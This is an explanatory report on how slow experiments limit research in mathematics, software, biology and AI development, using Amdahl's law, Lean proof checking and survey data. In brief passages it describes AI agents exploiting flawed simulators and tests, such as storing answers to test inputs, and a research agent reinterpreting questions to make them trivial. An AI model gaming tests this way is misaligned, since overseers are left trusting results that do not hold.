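# How much research in mathematics, software, chemistry, biology and hardware depends on slow experiments

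## What is an experimental bottleneck, and how can its severity be measured?

Researchers test ideas to find out whether they are right, and the wait for a result varies enormously between fields. Suppose a mathematician writes a short proof in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formally written proof). Lean accepts or rejects the proof within seconds, so the mathematician can quickly fix a faulty line and try again. Now suppose a pharmacologist has an idea that was equally hard to come up with, for a drug that might slow a disease of old age. Testing it in mice takes months, because somebody has to obtain the compound, dose the animals and let them grow old.

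An experimental bottleneck is a point where progress has to wait for a test result, so more thinking alone does not speed it up. Such bottlenecks are severe in pharmacology and almost absent in mathematics. They matter more now that AI systems can produce hypotheses, proofs and code in bulk, because more ideas do little for a field in which tests set the pace. They also matter for security. Some writers on AI expect that a state, a company or an AI system could use faster research to win a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to stop all others from catching up or resisting. If that research depends on slow experiments, rivals have time to respond.

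### Six measures

Loop time is the time from having an idea to learning from a test whether it works. It includes designing the test, ordering materials, running the test and analysing the data. A reaction that finishes in an hour can therefore have a loop time of three weeks if the reagent comes from abroad.

Cost per test covers money, materials and scarce machine time, and it can rise or fall over time. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug in the United States has doubled roughly every nine years, a trend called Eroom's law. They cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for the full cost of a new drug. In particle physics, a test may need time on a machine like the Large Hadron Collider,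 which took years to build.

The number of tests that can run at once depends mostly on equipment, staff and money. Serial depth is the number of tests that researchers must run one after another because each depends on the last result. With enough equipment, a chemist can test a thousand known compounds at once to find which dissolves a certain plastic, so the serial depth is one. If a chemist improves a catalyst by altering it, measuring it and altering it again, the serial depth is the number of rounds.

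Too little capacity and a long chain of dependent rounds can both make a project slow, but they need different remedies. Latency is how long one result takes to arrive, and throughput is how many results arrive per week. A laboratory whose test lasts two weeks and whose incubators hold 100 samples has a latency of two weeks and a throughput of 50 results a week. Screening 1,000 independent samples there takes ten batches, or 20 weeks. A project of ten dependent rounds, with a handful of samples in each, also takes 20 weeks. If the laboratory buys nine more sets of incubators, the screening takes only two weeks, but the ten-round project still takes 20.

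If a project needs N tests, can run P at a time, and each test takes time L, the project takes at least L × N/P. It also takes at least L × D, where D is the serial depth, the number of rounds of tests that must happen one after another. Spending money on more capacity raises P, which lowers L × N/P, but only faster tests or fewer rounds lower L × D.

Fidelity is how well a quick test or simulation predicts the result that matters. Once Lean has accepted a proof, nobody needs a slower test of the same formal statement. Few tests in laboratory biology have such high fidelity, and researchers often accept lower fidelity to save time. A comment on Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives an example from Robin, an AI system that proposed a treatment for a common form of blindness. Robin had suggested a test using retinal cells taken fresh from tissue and fragments of light-sensing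 cells. The laboratory used a standard cell line and beads instead because they were quicker to get.

The higher a simulation's fidelity, the more slow tests it can save. Suppose one candidate drug in 100 works, and a fast simulation passes 90% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones. About 11 of every 100 candidates go on to the slow test, and researchers run 12 slow tests per success instead of 100. If the simulation passed only 1% of the bad candidates, they would still need about two slow tests per success.

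Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations as filters, but they doubt that simulations can replace experiments. Many simulations are crude approximations of the real process, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. Old data, such as hospital records, can show that two things go together under past conditions, but without further assumptions it cannot show what a new treatment would do.

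The sixth measure, irreducible time, is the part of a project that better reasoning or faster handling cannot shorten, such as the time an organism takes to grow. For a chain of dependent tests, it equals the smallest number of rounds that even an excellent reasoner would need, multiplied by the physical duration of each round. Researchers usually know the duration but not the smallest number of rounds, and much of the disagreement about how far AI can speed up science is about that number. If a better theory rules out dead ends and cuts 20 rounds of a two-week test to five, then 30 of the original 40 weeks were not irreducible.

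### Physical limits and permits

Slow natural processes are only one cause of long loop times. Blekhman divides the delays in biomedical research into physical, institutional and human ones. On the physical side, cell lines have to grow, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. The institutional delays are at least as long. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Ethics approval for work on people or animals, biosafety clearance, and contracts between universities over data and materials each add months, and revisions after peer review can take years. The human delays include training scientists, hiring them and getting them visas.

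Money or authority can remove some of these delays, but not all. A government can waive an approval and a rich company doesn't need a grant, but neither can make a cell line grow on demand. Peer review delays everyone except the team that ran the test, which already has its result, and an actor working in secret skips it. Figures on the ordinary pace of academic science are therefore a poor guide to what a determined and well-funded project could do.

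Capable, a startup in San Francisco, gives some idea of how much of the usual wait can be removed. The company announced a laboratory that goes from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. As Blekhman points out, only one of its six modules is the AI that designs the drugs. The company shortened the process by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman reads this as evidence that the speed came from reorganising the wet lab (a laboratory that handles real chemicals, cells or tissue), which seems right. If so, a good part of the normal loop time in early drug testing was avoidable. But the 24 hours can only apply to effects that appear within a day, so testing a drug against a disease of old age would take as long at Capable as anywhere else.

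Clinical trials are partly a regulatory bottleneck and partly a physical one. Regulators require them, but dropping the requirement would not remove the need for enough patients to distinguish a modest benefit from chance. Tomašev and colleagues stress that volunteers are limited and that recruitment problems often delay trials or end them early. They add that AI could make this worse if it leads to treatments for narrower groups of patients, because each trial would then draw on a smaller pool and take longer to fill.

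### The time formula and its ceiling

A simple formula connects these measures to the speed of a whole project:

total time = compressible time / speed-up + irreducible time

Compressible time is everything that better reasoning or faster handling can shorten, and the speed-up is the factor by which they shorten it. Write f for the irreducible share of the original project and S for the speed-up of the rest. The whole project then goes

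1 / ((1 − f)/S + f)

times faster. However large S becomes, the result never exceeds 1/f. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors cannot speed up the part of a program that has to run in sequence.

In a 1,000-day project with an irreducible share of 5%, a 100-fold speed-up shortens the 950 compressible days to 9.5. The other 50 days remain, so the project takes 59.5 days, which is about 17 times faster. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

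| Irreducible share | Rest goes 10× faster | Rest goes 100× faster | Rest goes 1,000× faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9× | 91× | 500× | 1,000× |
| 5% | 6.9× | 17× | 19.6× | 20× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

Speeding up reasoning 1,000-fold instead of 100-fold greatly increases overall speed when the irreducible share is 0.1%, but barely changes it when the share is 50%. With a 100-fold speed-up, cutting the irreducible share from 50% to 25% nearly doubles the overall speed, from 2 to 3.9 times the original. No increase in reasoning speed alone could do as much if the share stayed at 50%.

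Blekhman applies the same law to the tasks that AI speeds up. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses make up 5% of a project's timeline, a 100-fold speed-up of those tasks shortens the project by less than 5%. The example shows that AI saves little time if it speeds up only these tasks. However, the 5% is an illustration, not a measurement, and the remaining 95% includes grant applications and approvals as well as growing cells, so the share of biomedical research that cannot be sped up must be smaller than 95%.

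The formula assumes that the parts of a project happen one after another, which is not always true in practice. If a biologist analyses last month's data while this month's cells grow, automating the analysis saves working hours but doesn't shorten the project. Work counts as compressible time only if something else is waiting for it. Most of the evidence on AI and science measures working hours, so it can easily overstate how much sooner results will come.

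### Has the bottleneck moved?

*Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), a Google DeepMind essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that AI agents have made ideas and candidate solutions abundant and fairly easy to produce, while refuting them is still slow because it takes physical and institutional work. Mathematics and computer science are the main exceptions, since a computer can check a proof in Lean without a laboratory. Automated laboratories may help, but so far they suit only some fields, cost a lot and are at an early stage, and they cannot speed up the growth of a cell line or a chemical reaction. The company sells AI and is investing in automated laboratories, so it has an interest in persuading governments to pay for both. But an AI developer gains little by admitting that its products do almost nothing to speed up the slowest part of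 science, which makes the admission easier to believe.

In the essay's best-known example, the microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Before the team published its answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's agent for generating hypotheses. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first was the team's own. As the essay says, an early hint of that kind would have spared the team years. But in 2024 people could tell that the first explanation was correct only because the laboratory had already done the experiments. Co-Scientist might have reduced the number of rounds, but each remaining round would have taken as long as before.

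A second case in the essay includes the laboratory test. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring behind many deaths from cirrhosis. Peltz chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In assays on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to estimate a hit rate, and drugs that work in liver cells may not work in patients. But choosing better candidates reduces the number of wasted tests, even if each test takes just as long.

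A September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's FutureTech research group surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). It also used about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. The surveyed scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

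A growing backlog means that ideas arrive faster than laboratories finish testing them. The survey cannot show whether any single test has become slower or how much of the wait is unavoidable. A bottleneck can also move downstream without the field slowing down, because when the early stages of a process get faster, the later stages become the limit even while total output rises.

In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Mihai Codreanu, Gamble (2026) reports that nearly a quarter of all survey respondents named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint. As one would expect, the share was higher in the physical sciences and engineering, but only modestly, at closer to a third. Most respondents in those fields still named something else, so the survey does not support the view that experiments are the main limit for most scientists.

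Checking AI output uses up part of the time AI saves. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Gamble reports that the share was highest in health and the life sciences, where checking can mean a test in a wet lab. In mathematics or computer science, it means reviewing a proof or some code. Checking a prediction about a physical thing means running the experiment, so in those cases the survey's "checking time" is time spent on the experimental bottleneck.

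The sample is the study's main weakness. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, and Hall notes that frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Frequent users' reading, coding and writing have sped up most, so the 44% and 41% probably overstate the change among scientists in general, though they may fairly describe what happens once a scientist uses AI heavily. The scientists also answered from memory about a two-year period in which other things changed, including US research budgets. The team did not measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble he suspects that many deserve a test, but if most were poor, a longer list would be weak evidence of a bottleneck.

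Records of actual use are consistent with the survey. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific use. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with the company's models. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for only about 12% of the sessions. Scientists hardly used the models for the tasks least suited to AI, which include most physical work.

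Anthropic also modelled a scenario in which AI takes over every non-physical stage of research while budgets stay the same. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing, mathematics and statistics, and three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. In a scenario with the AI of late 2026 and wide adoption, the modelled gains were about 2 times in computing and 1.4 times in chemistry.

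Under Amdahl's law, a physical share of 40% limits the gain to a factor of 2.5, which is lower than the model's three to four. This is most likely because scientists in the model can make up for scarce bench work with more thinking, for instance by choosing experiments better (economists call the ease of such a swap the elasticity of substitution). It is not known whether they could do so in practice. The 40% is also a share of working hours, and mice keep aging when nobody is at work. Measured in calendar time, the share that cannot be sped up would be larger for many biology projects, and the gain in speed would be smaller. A laboratory might get three times as many results from its budget and still wait almost as long for each of them.

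## What limits mathematics when proofs can be checked by computer?

Mathematicians do almost no physical work, which is why Anthropic's model predicted one of its largest gains for their field. Proof assistants such as Lean also give them a fast and unusually reliable way to check proofs. In 2026, AI systems used such checks to help settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Most of the remaining delays in the field occur before or after a proof is checked.

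### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura wrote the first version of Lean in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Mathematicians adopted it later. A small theorem used as an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) can illustrate how Lean works: x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

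First, somebody formalizes the statement, which means writing it in Lean's language so that every symbol has an exact definition. It would read roughly "for every real number x, if x ≥ −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0". The definitions of "real number" and "≥" come from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and of theorems that people have proved in Lean.

The author then writes the proof in Lean. The expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, x + 1 is not negative because x ≥ −1, and the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. Lean expands these steps into a much longer chain of elementary inferences.

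A small program called the kernel then checks that each inference in the chain follows from the axioms, from a definition or from something it has already accepted. If they all do, Lean accepts the theorem. If the author had mixed up the factors and written (x − 1)(x + 1)², which multiplies out to x³ + x² − x − 1, Lean would have reported an error at that step and the theorem would have remained unproved.

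Users need to trust only the kernel. An AI system can find the steps of a proof by any method, however unreliable, because the kernel checks them all. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

A proof can pass the kernel's check without establishing the intended result. An author can add an axiom that assumes what needs to be proved, or leave a gap with "sorry", Lean's keyword for a step to be filled in later. A search of the code finds both. It is harder to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that an error there triggers no warning and leaves a true theorem about the wrong thing.

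### Search and checking in one loop

When an attempt fails, Lean's error message can go straight back to the AI system, which changes the proof and tries again. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) attributes the speed of such fields to the fact that a computer both produces and tests the candidates, so no physical experiment interrupts the search. Each round takes a few seconds for a short proof, so even a long series of rounds that each depend on the previous one takes little time. Ten thousand such rounds take about 28 hours at ten seconds each, but would take almost 400 years if each required a two-week laboratory test.

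Developers also use such tests to train their models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for solving tasks that have objectively correct answers. Unsolved mathematical problems are particularly valuable for this because a formal check can verify the answers, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, on about 80 million statements in Lean, as Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reports. A chemistry laboratory would have to run 80 million reactions to get as many results.

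However, working in Lean throughout can slow a model down. The mathematician Sang-il Oum told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof was slow because it had to prove from scratch any known theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model that reasons in ordinary language can cite the theorem instead. For its best-known results of October 2026, OpenAI had its models write the proof in ordinary language and then translate it into Lean, which took about a day.

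### What AI systems proved in 2026

At the end of 2025 the results were still modest. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. One AI component proposed a proof, a second looked for errors and a third made revisions. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*, 200 of the answers were clear enough to grade. Of these, 137 were wrong, 50 were correct only because Aletheia had reinterpreted the question in a way that made it trivial, and 13 (6.5%) were useful. The component that checked for errors was itself a language model, so its approval did not guarantee that a proof was correct.

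By August 2026 an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had found ten new results in fields from coding theory to group theory. The model then formalized each argument in Lean. The tokens needed to find the results would have cost about $2,000 in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time.

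On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That is roughly one family for every 11 problems, while Aletheia produced one useful answer for every 54. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the problem lists differ and, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes, the 722 manuscripts are those that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. The difference in difficulty is more informative. Aletheia's developers called the Erdős problems it had solved rather elementary, whereas the October collection includes a result on the Riemann zeta function that the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had not expected to see proved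 in his lifetime.

OpenAI's models then disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and had the disproof in Lean the next day. Hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard problem about whether a logical formula can be made true, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. On 18 October the models proved the local smoothing conjecture, and the Lean version was ready the next day, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026). The 1991 conjecture says that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. People had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. It also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, which both follow from local smoothing.

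The Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, began serious work on it with the company's model Claude on 6 October and had a proof of a more general version on 16 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He published it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. A month earlier, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested that people and AI together might prove the hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan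 Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem dates from the late 1970s and compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of the same products, but in the determinant half of them carry a minus sign. The signs allow shortcuts that let a computer work out the determinant of a large table quickly. The proofs, both of which have Lean versions, show that, over ordinary numbers, no method that uses only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent.

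The less famous degree-diameter problem shows the pace well. The problem is to find the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps of each other. With three links and two steps, for instance, the maximum is ten points. Finding a larger network is hard, but a computer can check one exactly by counting points and measuring paths. Mathematicians keep a public table of the records for 126 combinations of links and steps. DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in 2026 up to 7 October, spread over 80 of the combinations. That is an average of more than two for each combination that changed, so some new records were beaten within months. The log is incomplete for earlier years, and the count does not show that AI caused the rise.

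### What still takes time

The cost of computing power limits who can attempt the hardest problems. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof took as many as 10,000 agents and reportedly millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, while a single agent with a single prompt produced nearly all the results published on 6 October. This cost is not an experimental bottleneck, because the money buys more thinking, which is what the problems require.

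Checking even a huge proof takes very little time. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran several checkers on Alpöge's proof. One accepted it after 27 minutes and 42 seconds and another after 3 minutes and 15 seconds, HeadTopics reports. The slower of these runs took less than 0.05% of the six weeks that the research took. If everything except that check could be sped up without limit, Amdahl's law would allow the whole project to go more than 2,000 times faster. Other checks took longer, and Lean's official kernel was still checking the full proof on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Even so, nobody had to wait more than a day for a reliable answer.

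Translating a proof into Lean used to be much slower than checking it. For the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out, mathematicians mapped all the statements the proof needed. Software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend then volunteered to formalize them one at a time, as the project's leader recalls in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). The delay still mattered in September 2026, when Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, working with Alpöge on fluid equations, published three results but held back a fourth because its Lean verification had not finished, according to Computational Complexity. OpenAI's one-day translations a month later suggest that this wait is disappearing.

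People still have to check some proofs by hand. Many of the 722 manuscripts have no Lean version, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of those may contain errors. The company also has a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is correct. Reviewing it by hand is slow, but requires only reasoning and no experiments.

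Checking that a formal statement means what it should is harder for some statements than for others. For the Riemann hypothesis it was easy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version in Mathlib more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. The statement is only a few lines long. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a point other than 1 or a negative even number, that point has real part ½. The point 1 is excluded because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. A specialist can read such a statement in minutes, however long the proof is. A theorem that needs dozens of new definitions takes longer to check, because each of them could be subtly wrong.

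Matching a whole paper to its Lean version is much harder. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the wrong factorisation from the small theorem above and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the right factors, so Lean had not checked the argument that the user wrote. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes release. In one estimate, the paper controls a solution with four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the Lean code needs five. Hansen still thinks the Lean code proves the theorem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, mathematicians who want to build on a step in the paper have to check that step themselves.

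Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim covers every possible text, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, so people can still check the translation of a particular statement, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

Somebody must also choose the problems. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, notes that once people knew which ten problems Astra had solved, they could get older models to solve some of them too. The older models could have found those proofs earlier, but nobody had asked them to. When a model can attempt 4,000 problems in one evaluation, a developer hardly needs to choose among well-known ones. Inventing questions worth asking takes more judgement, and an answer's importance may become clear only years later. Those years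 are mostly spent waiting for other mathematicians to think of uses for the result, not testing it.

Human understanding is now the slowest part of work on computer-checked proofs. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's observation that nobody, including Alpöge, yet fully understands the Riemann proof. Mathematicians expect to need months to understand it. Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) reports that one team has made a start by compressing the proof's 17 million lines to about 76,000. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the complexity theorist Yuen describes the same trouble with a much shorter proof. The paper presenting that proof spent pages on routine preparation and introduced the crucial idea deep in the text without comment,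 and the Lean version gave him no understanding at all.

STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, as its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Authors may submit at most five papers in 2027. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at earlier editions. The five-paper limit should have reduced submissions, so the doubling may understate the growth in the number of papers being written. Unless the number of reviewers has also doubled, each has far more to read.

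The time people need to understand a proof is not an experimental bottleneck either, because understanding a proof doesn't test whether it is right. This delay also affects some people much more than others. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London argues in HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* that understanding the Riemann proof could lead to new conjectures and even new branches of mathematics. Mathematicians have to wait for those benefits. But an AI system can use a theorem in Lean as a step in its next proof as soon as the kernel has accepted it, whether or not anyone understands why it is true. A company that wanted only the results could therefore keep proving theorems without waiting for people to understand the earlier proofs.

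### Why instant checking does not make discovery easy

A fast checker helps only if the search produces something worth checking. A proof 1,000 symbols long, written with 100 different symbols, is one of 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A computer that checked a trillion strings every second would check only a negligible fraction of them before the sun burned out. The AI systems of 2026 succeeded because their guesses were far better than trying every string. Even so, most of the 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed led to no published result, although Lean could have checked a formal proof of any of them.

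P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Looking for a proof below a given length is one such problem. If P equalled NP and the method were fast in practice, a computer could find short proofs almost as easily as it checks them. Most experts believe that P does not equal NP, in which case no method finds short proofs quickly every time. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis leaves the question open. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the new algorithm for 3-SAT beats exponential time but is still not polynomial, which is the standard for "easy" here.

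P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026). After the run of results in November, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he saw no good approach and did not expect a person or a machine to find a proof in his lifetime. Lean could check a formal proof soon after somebody wrote one, but neither of them can predict from that how long the search will take.

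## How fast is feedback in software, and is AI research an exception?

Programmers get feedback about as quickly as mathematicians who work in Lean, but a passed test, unlike an accepted proof, covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Software is still one of the fastest fields because most errors show up within minutes and are easy to fix. AI research also consists largely of writing and running code, but its most important tests are training runs that can occupy thousands of chips for months. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much these runs limit the pace of AI progress.

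### From error messages to automatic scores

Suppose a programmer rewrites the part of an online shop that calculates discounts. The compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the machine, catches misspelled names and similar mistakes within seconds. Unit tests then run the new code on chosen inputs and compare each output with the right answer. A few thousand unit tests may take a minute. Slower tests run the whole shop with invented customers, which might take an hour for a large system. The programmer needs no new materials and can run the tests on a hundred machines at once.

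If a test returns a score instead of a pass or fail, a computer can also search for improvements. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches this way. A person supplies a working program and a way to score it, such as its running time. Google's Gemini models propose changes, a computer runs and scores each changed version, and the best versions become starting points for the next proposals. Most proposals can be useless, since a bad one takes up only the time needed to score it. A newer Google tool built partly on AlphaEvolve generates and scores thousands of versions of a program, according to Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026).

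AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by about 1%, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, a Romanian news report. The kernel is a small routine that runs directly on the chips to multiply matrices. By Amdahl's law, the two figures imply that it accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%.

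Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to speed up work on faster routines more than other parts of AI research, because testing a faster routine takes far fewer resources than testing a new architecture (the basic design of a model). They also note that some routines have limited room for improvement. A kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency, for example, can at best become twice as fast.

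### Where fast feedback ends

A program can pass every test and still not do what people need. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that success on benchmarks may not make real work more productive. They cite a study that concluded that many AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, would not be accepted into the real projects. A change can produce the right outputs and still be hard to read, duplicate existing code or break something the tests do not cover.

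Automated search makes this problem worse, because an AI agent can exploit a flawed test just as it can a flawed simulator. An agent asked to make a program faster might store the answers to the test inputs and skip the calculation. A programmer who notices this can write a better test, but has to read the code first, which takes much longer than compiling it.

Some questions can only be answered with live users. Suppose 5% of the visitors to the online shop buy something, and the owner wants to know whether a new layout raises that to 5.1%. By the usual statistical standards, the owner has to show each layout to about 750,000 people. With 100,000 visitors a day, the test takes 15 days, however quickly somebody wrote the new layout. A shop with ten times as many visitors would need a day and a half. But finding out whether customers will renew a yearly subscription takes a year for a shop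 of any size.

Other faults appear only once the software is in use. A program that fails to release a little memory after each request might run well for 40 days and then crash, so a one-hour test would miss the fault. Engineers can shorten this wait by sending 40 days' worth of requests in one day, if they suspect that the number of requests matters. They can look for rare random faults faster by running the program on more machines. To be 95% sure that a program fails less than once in 10,000 hours, they need about 30,000 hours without a failure, which 1,000 machines provide in 30 hours. Neither method helps much with faults that nobody has thought of, including security flaws discovered only when an attacker uses them.

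Most software companies accept this risk because they can release a change to 1% of users and withdraw it within minutes if something breaks. This lets them develop software faster than they could by relying on tests alone. Makers of pacemakers and aircraft controls cannot do this, because a single failure can kill.

### When the experiment is a training run

Suppose a researcher has an idea for helping language models handle long documents. An AI agent can write the code in an hour. To test the idea, the researcher trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares their errors. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison with larger models before adding it to the company's next main model.

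Experimental compute is the computing power that developers use for such tests, rather than for training or serving the final model. It accounts for most of the computing power used in research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI devoted about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 to experiments and only about 10% to the final training runs of its products.

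Small tests predict some large-scale results better than others. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, using scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its size and training data grow. But the benefit of some improvements depends on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high and fairly small gains when it is low, so a researcher who tested it only on tiny models would have underrated it.

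AI research therefore has two possible bottlenecks. The first is the number of chips a company has, which limits how many tests it can run at once. It can buy more, though chip factories take years to expand. The second is how long a full training run takes, which extra chips for side experiments do not shorten.

### A model of research with two inputs

A software intelligence explosion would be a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by better software on a fixed stock of chips. AI systems would improve the algorithms, the same chips could then run more or smarter AI researchers, and those researchers would improve the algorithms further. The main objection is that the researchers would soon be waiting for chips to test their ideas on.

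Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this objection in a formula. Research effort F combines research compute K with cognitive labour L, which people or AI systems can supply:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight on compute, γ, is between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips caps research effort. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), and effort keeps growing with labour, but ever more slowly.

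If compute and labour have equal weights, the effect of 100 times more labour with the same compute depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98 times its old level. At σ = 1, effort rises 10-fold, the square root of 100, and at σ = 2.58 it rises about 35-fold.

| σ | Effort with 100× labour | Effort with 10,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
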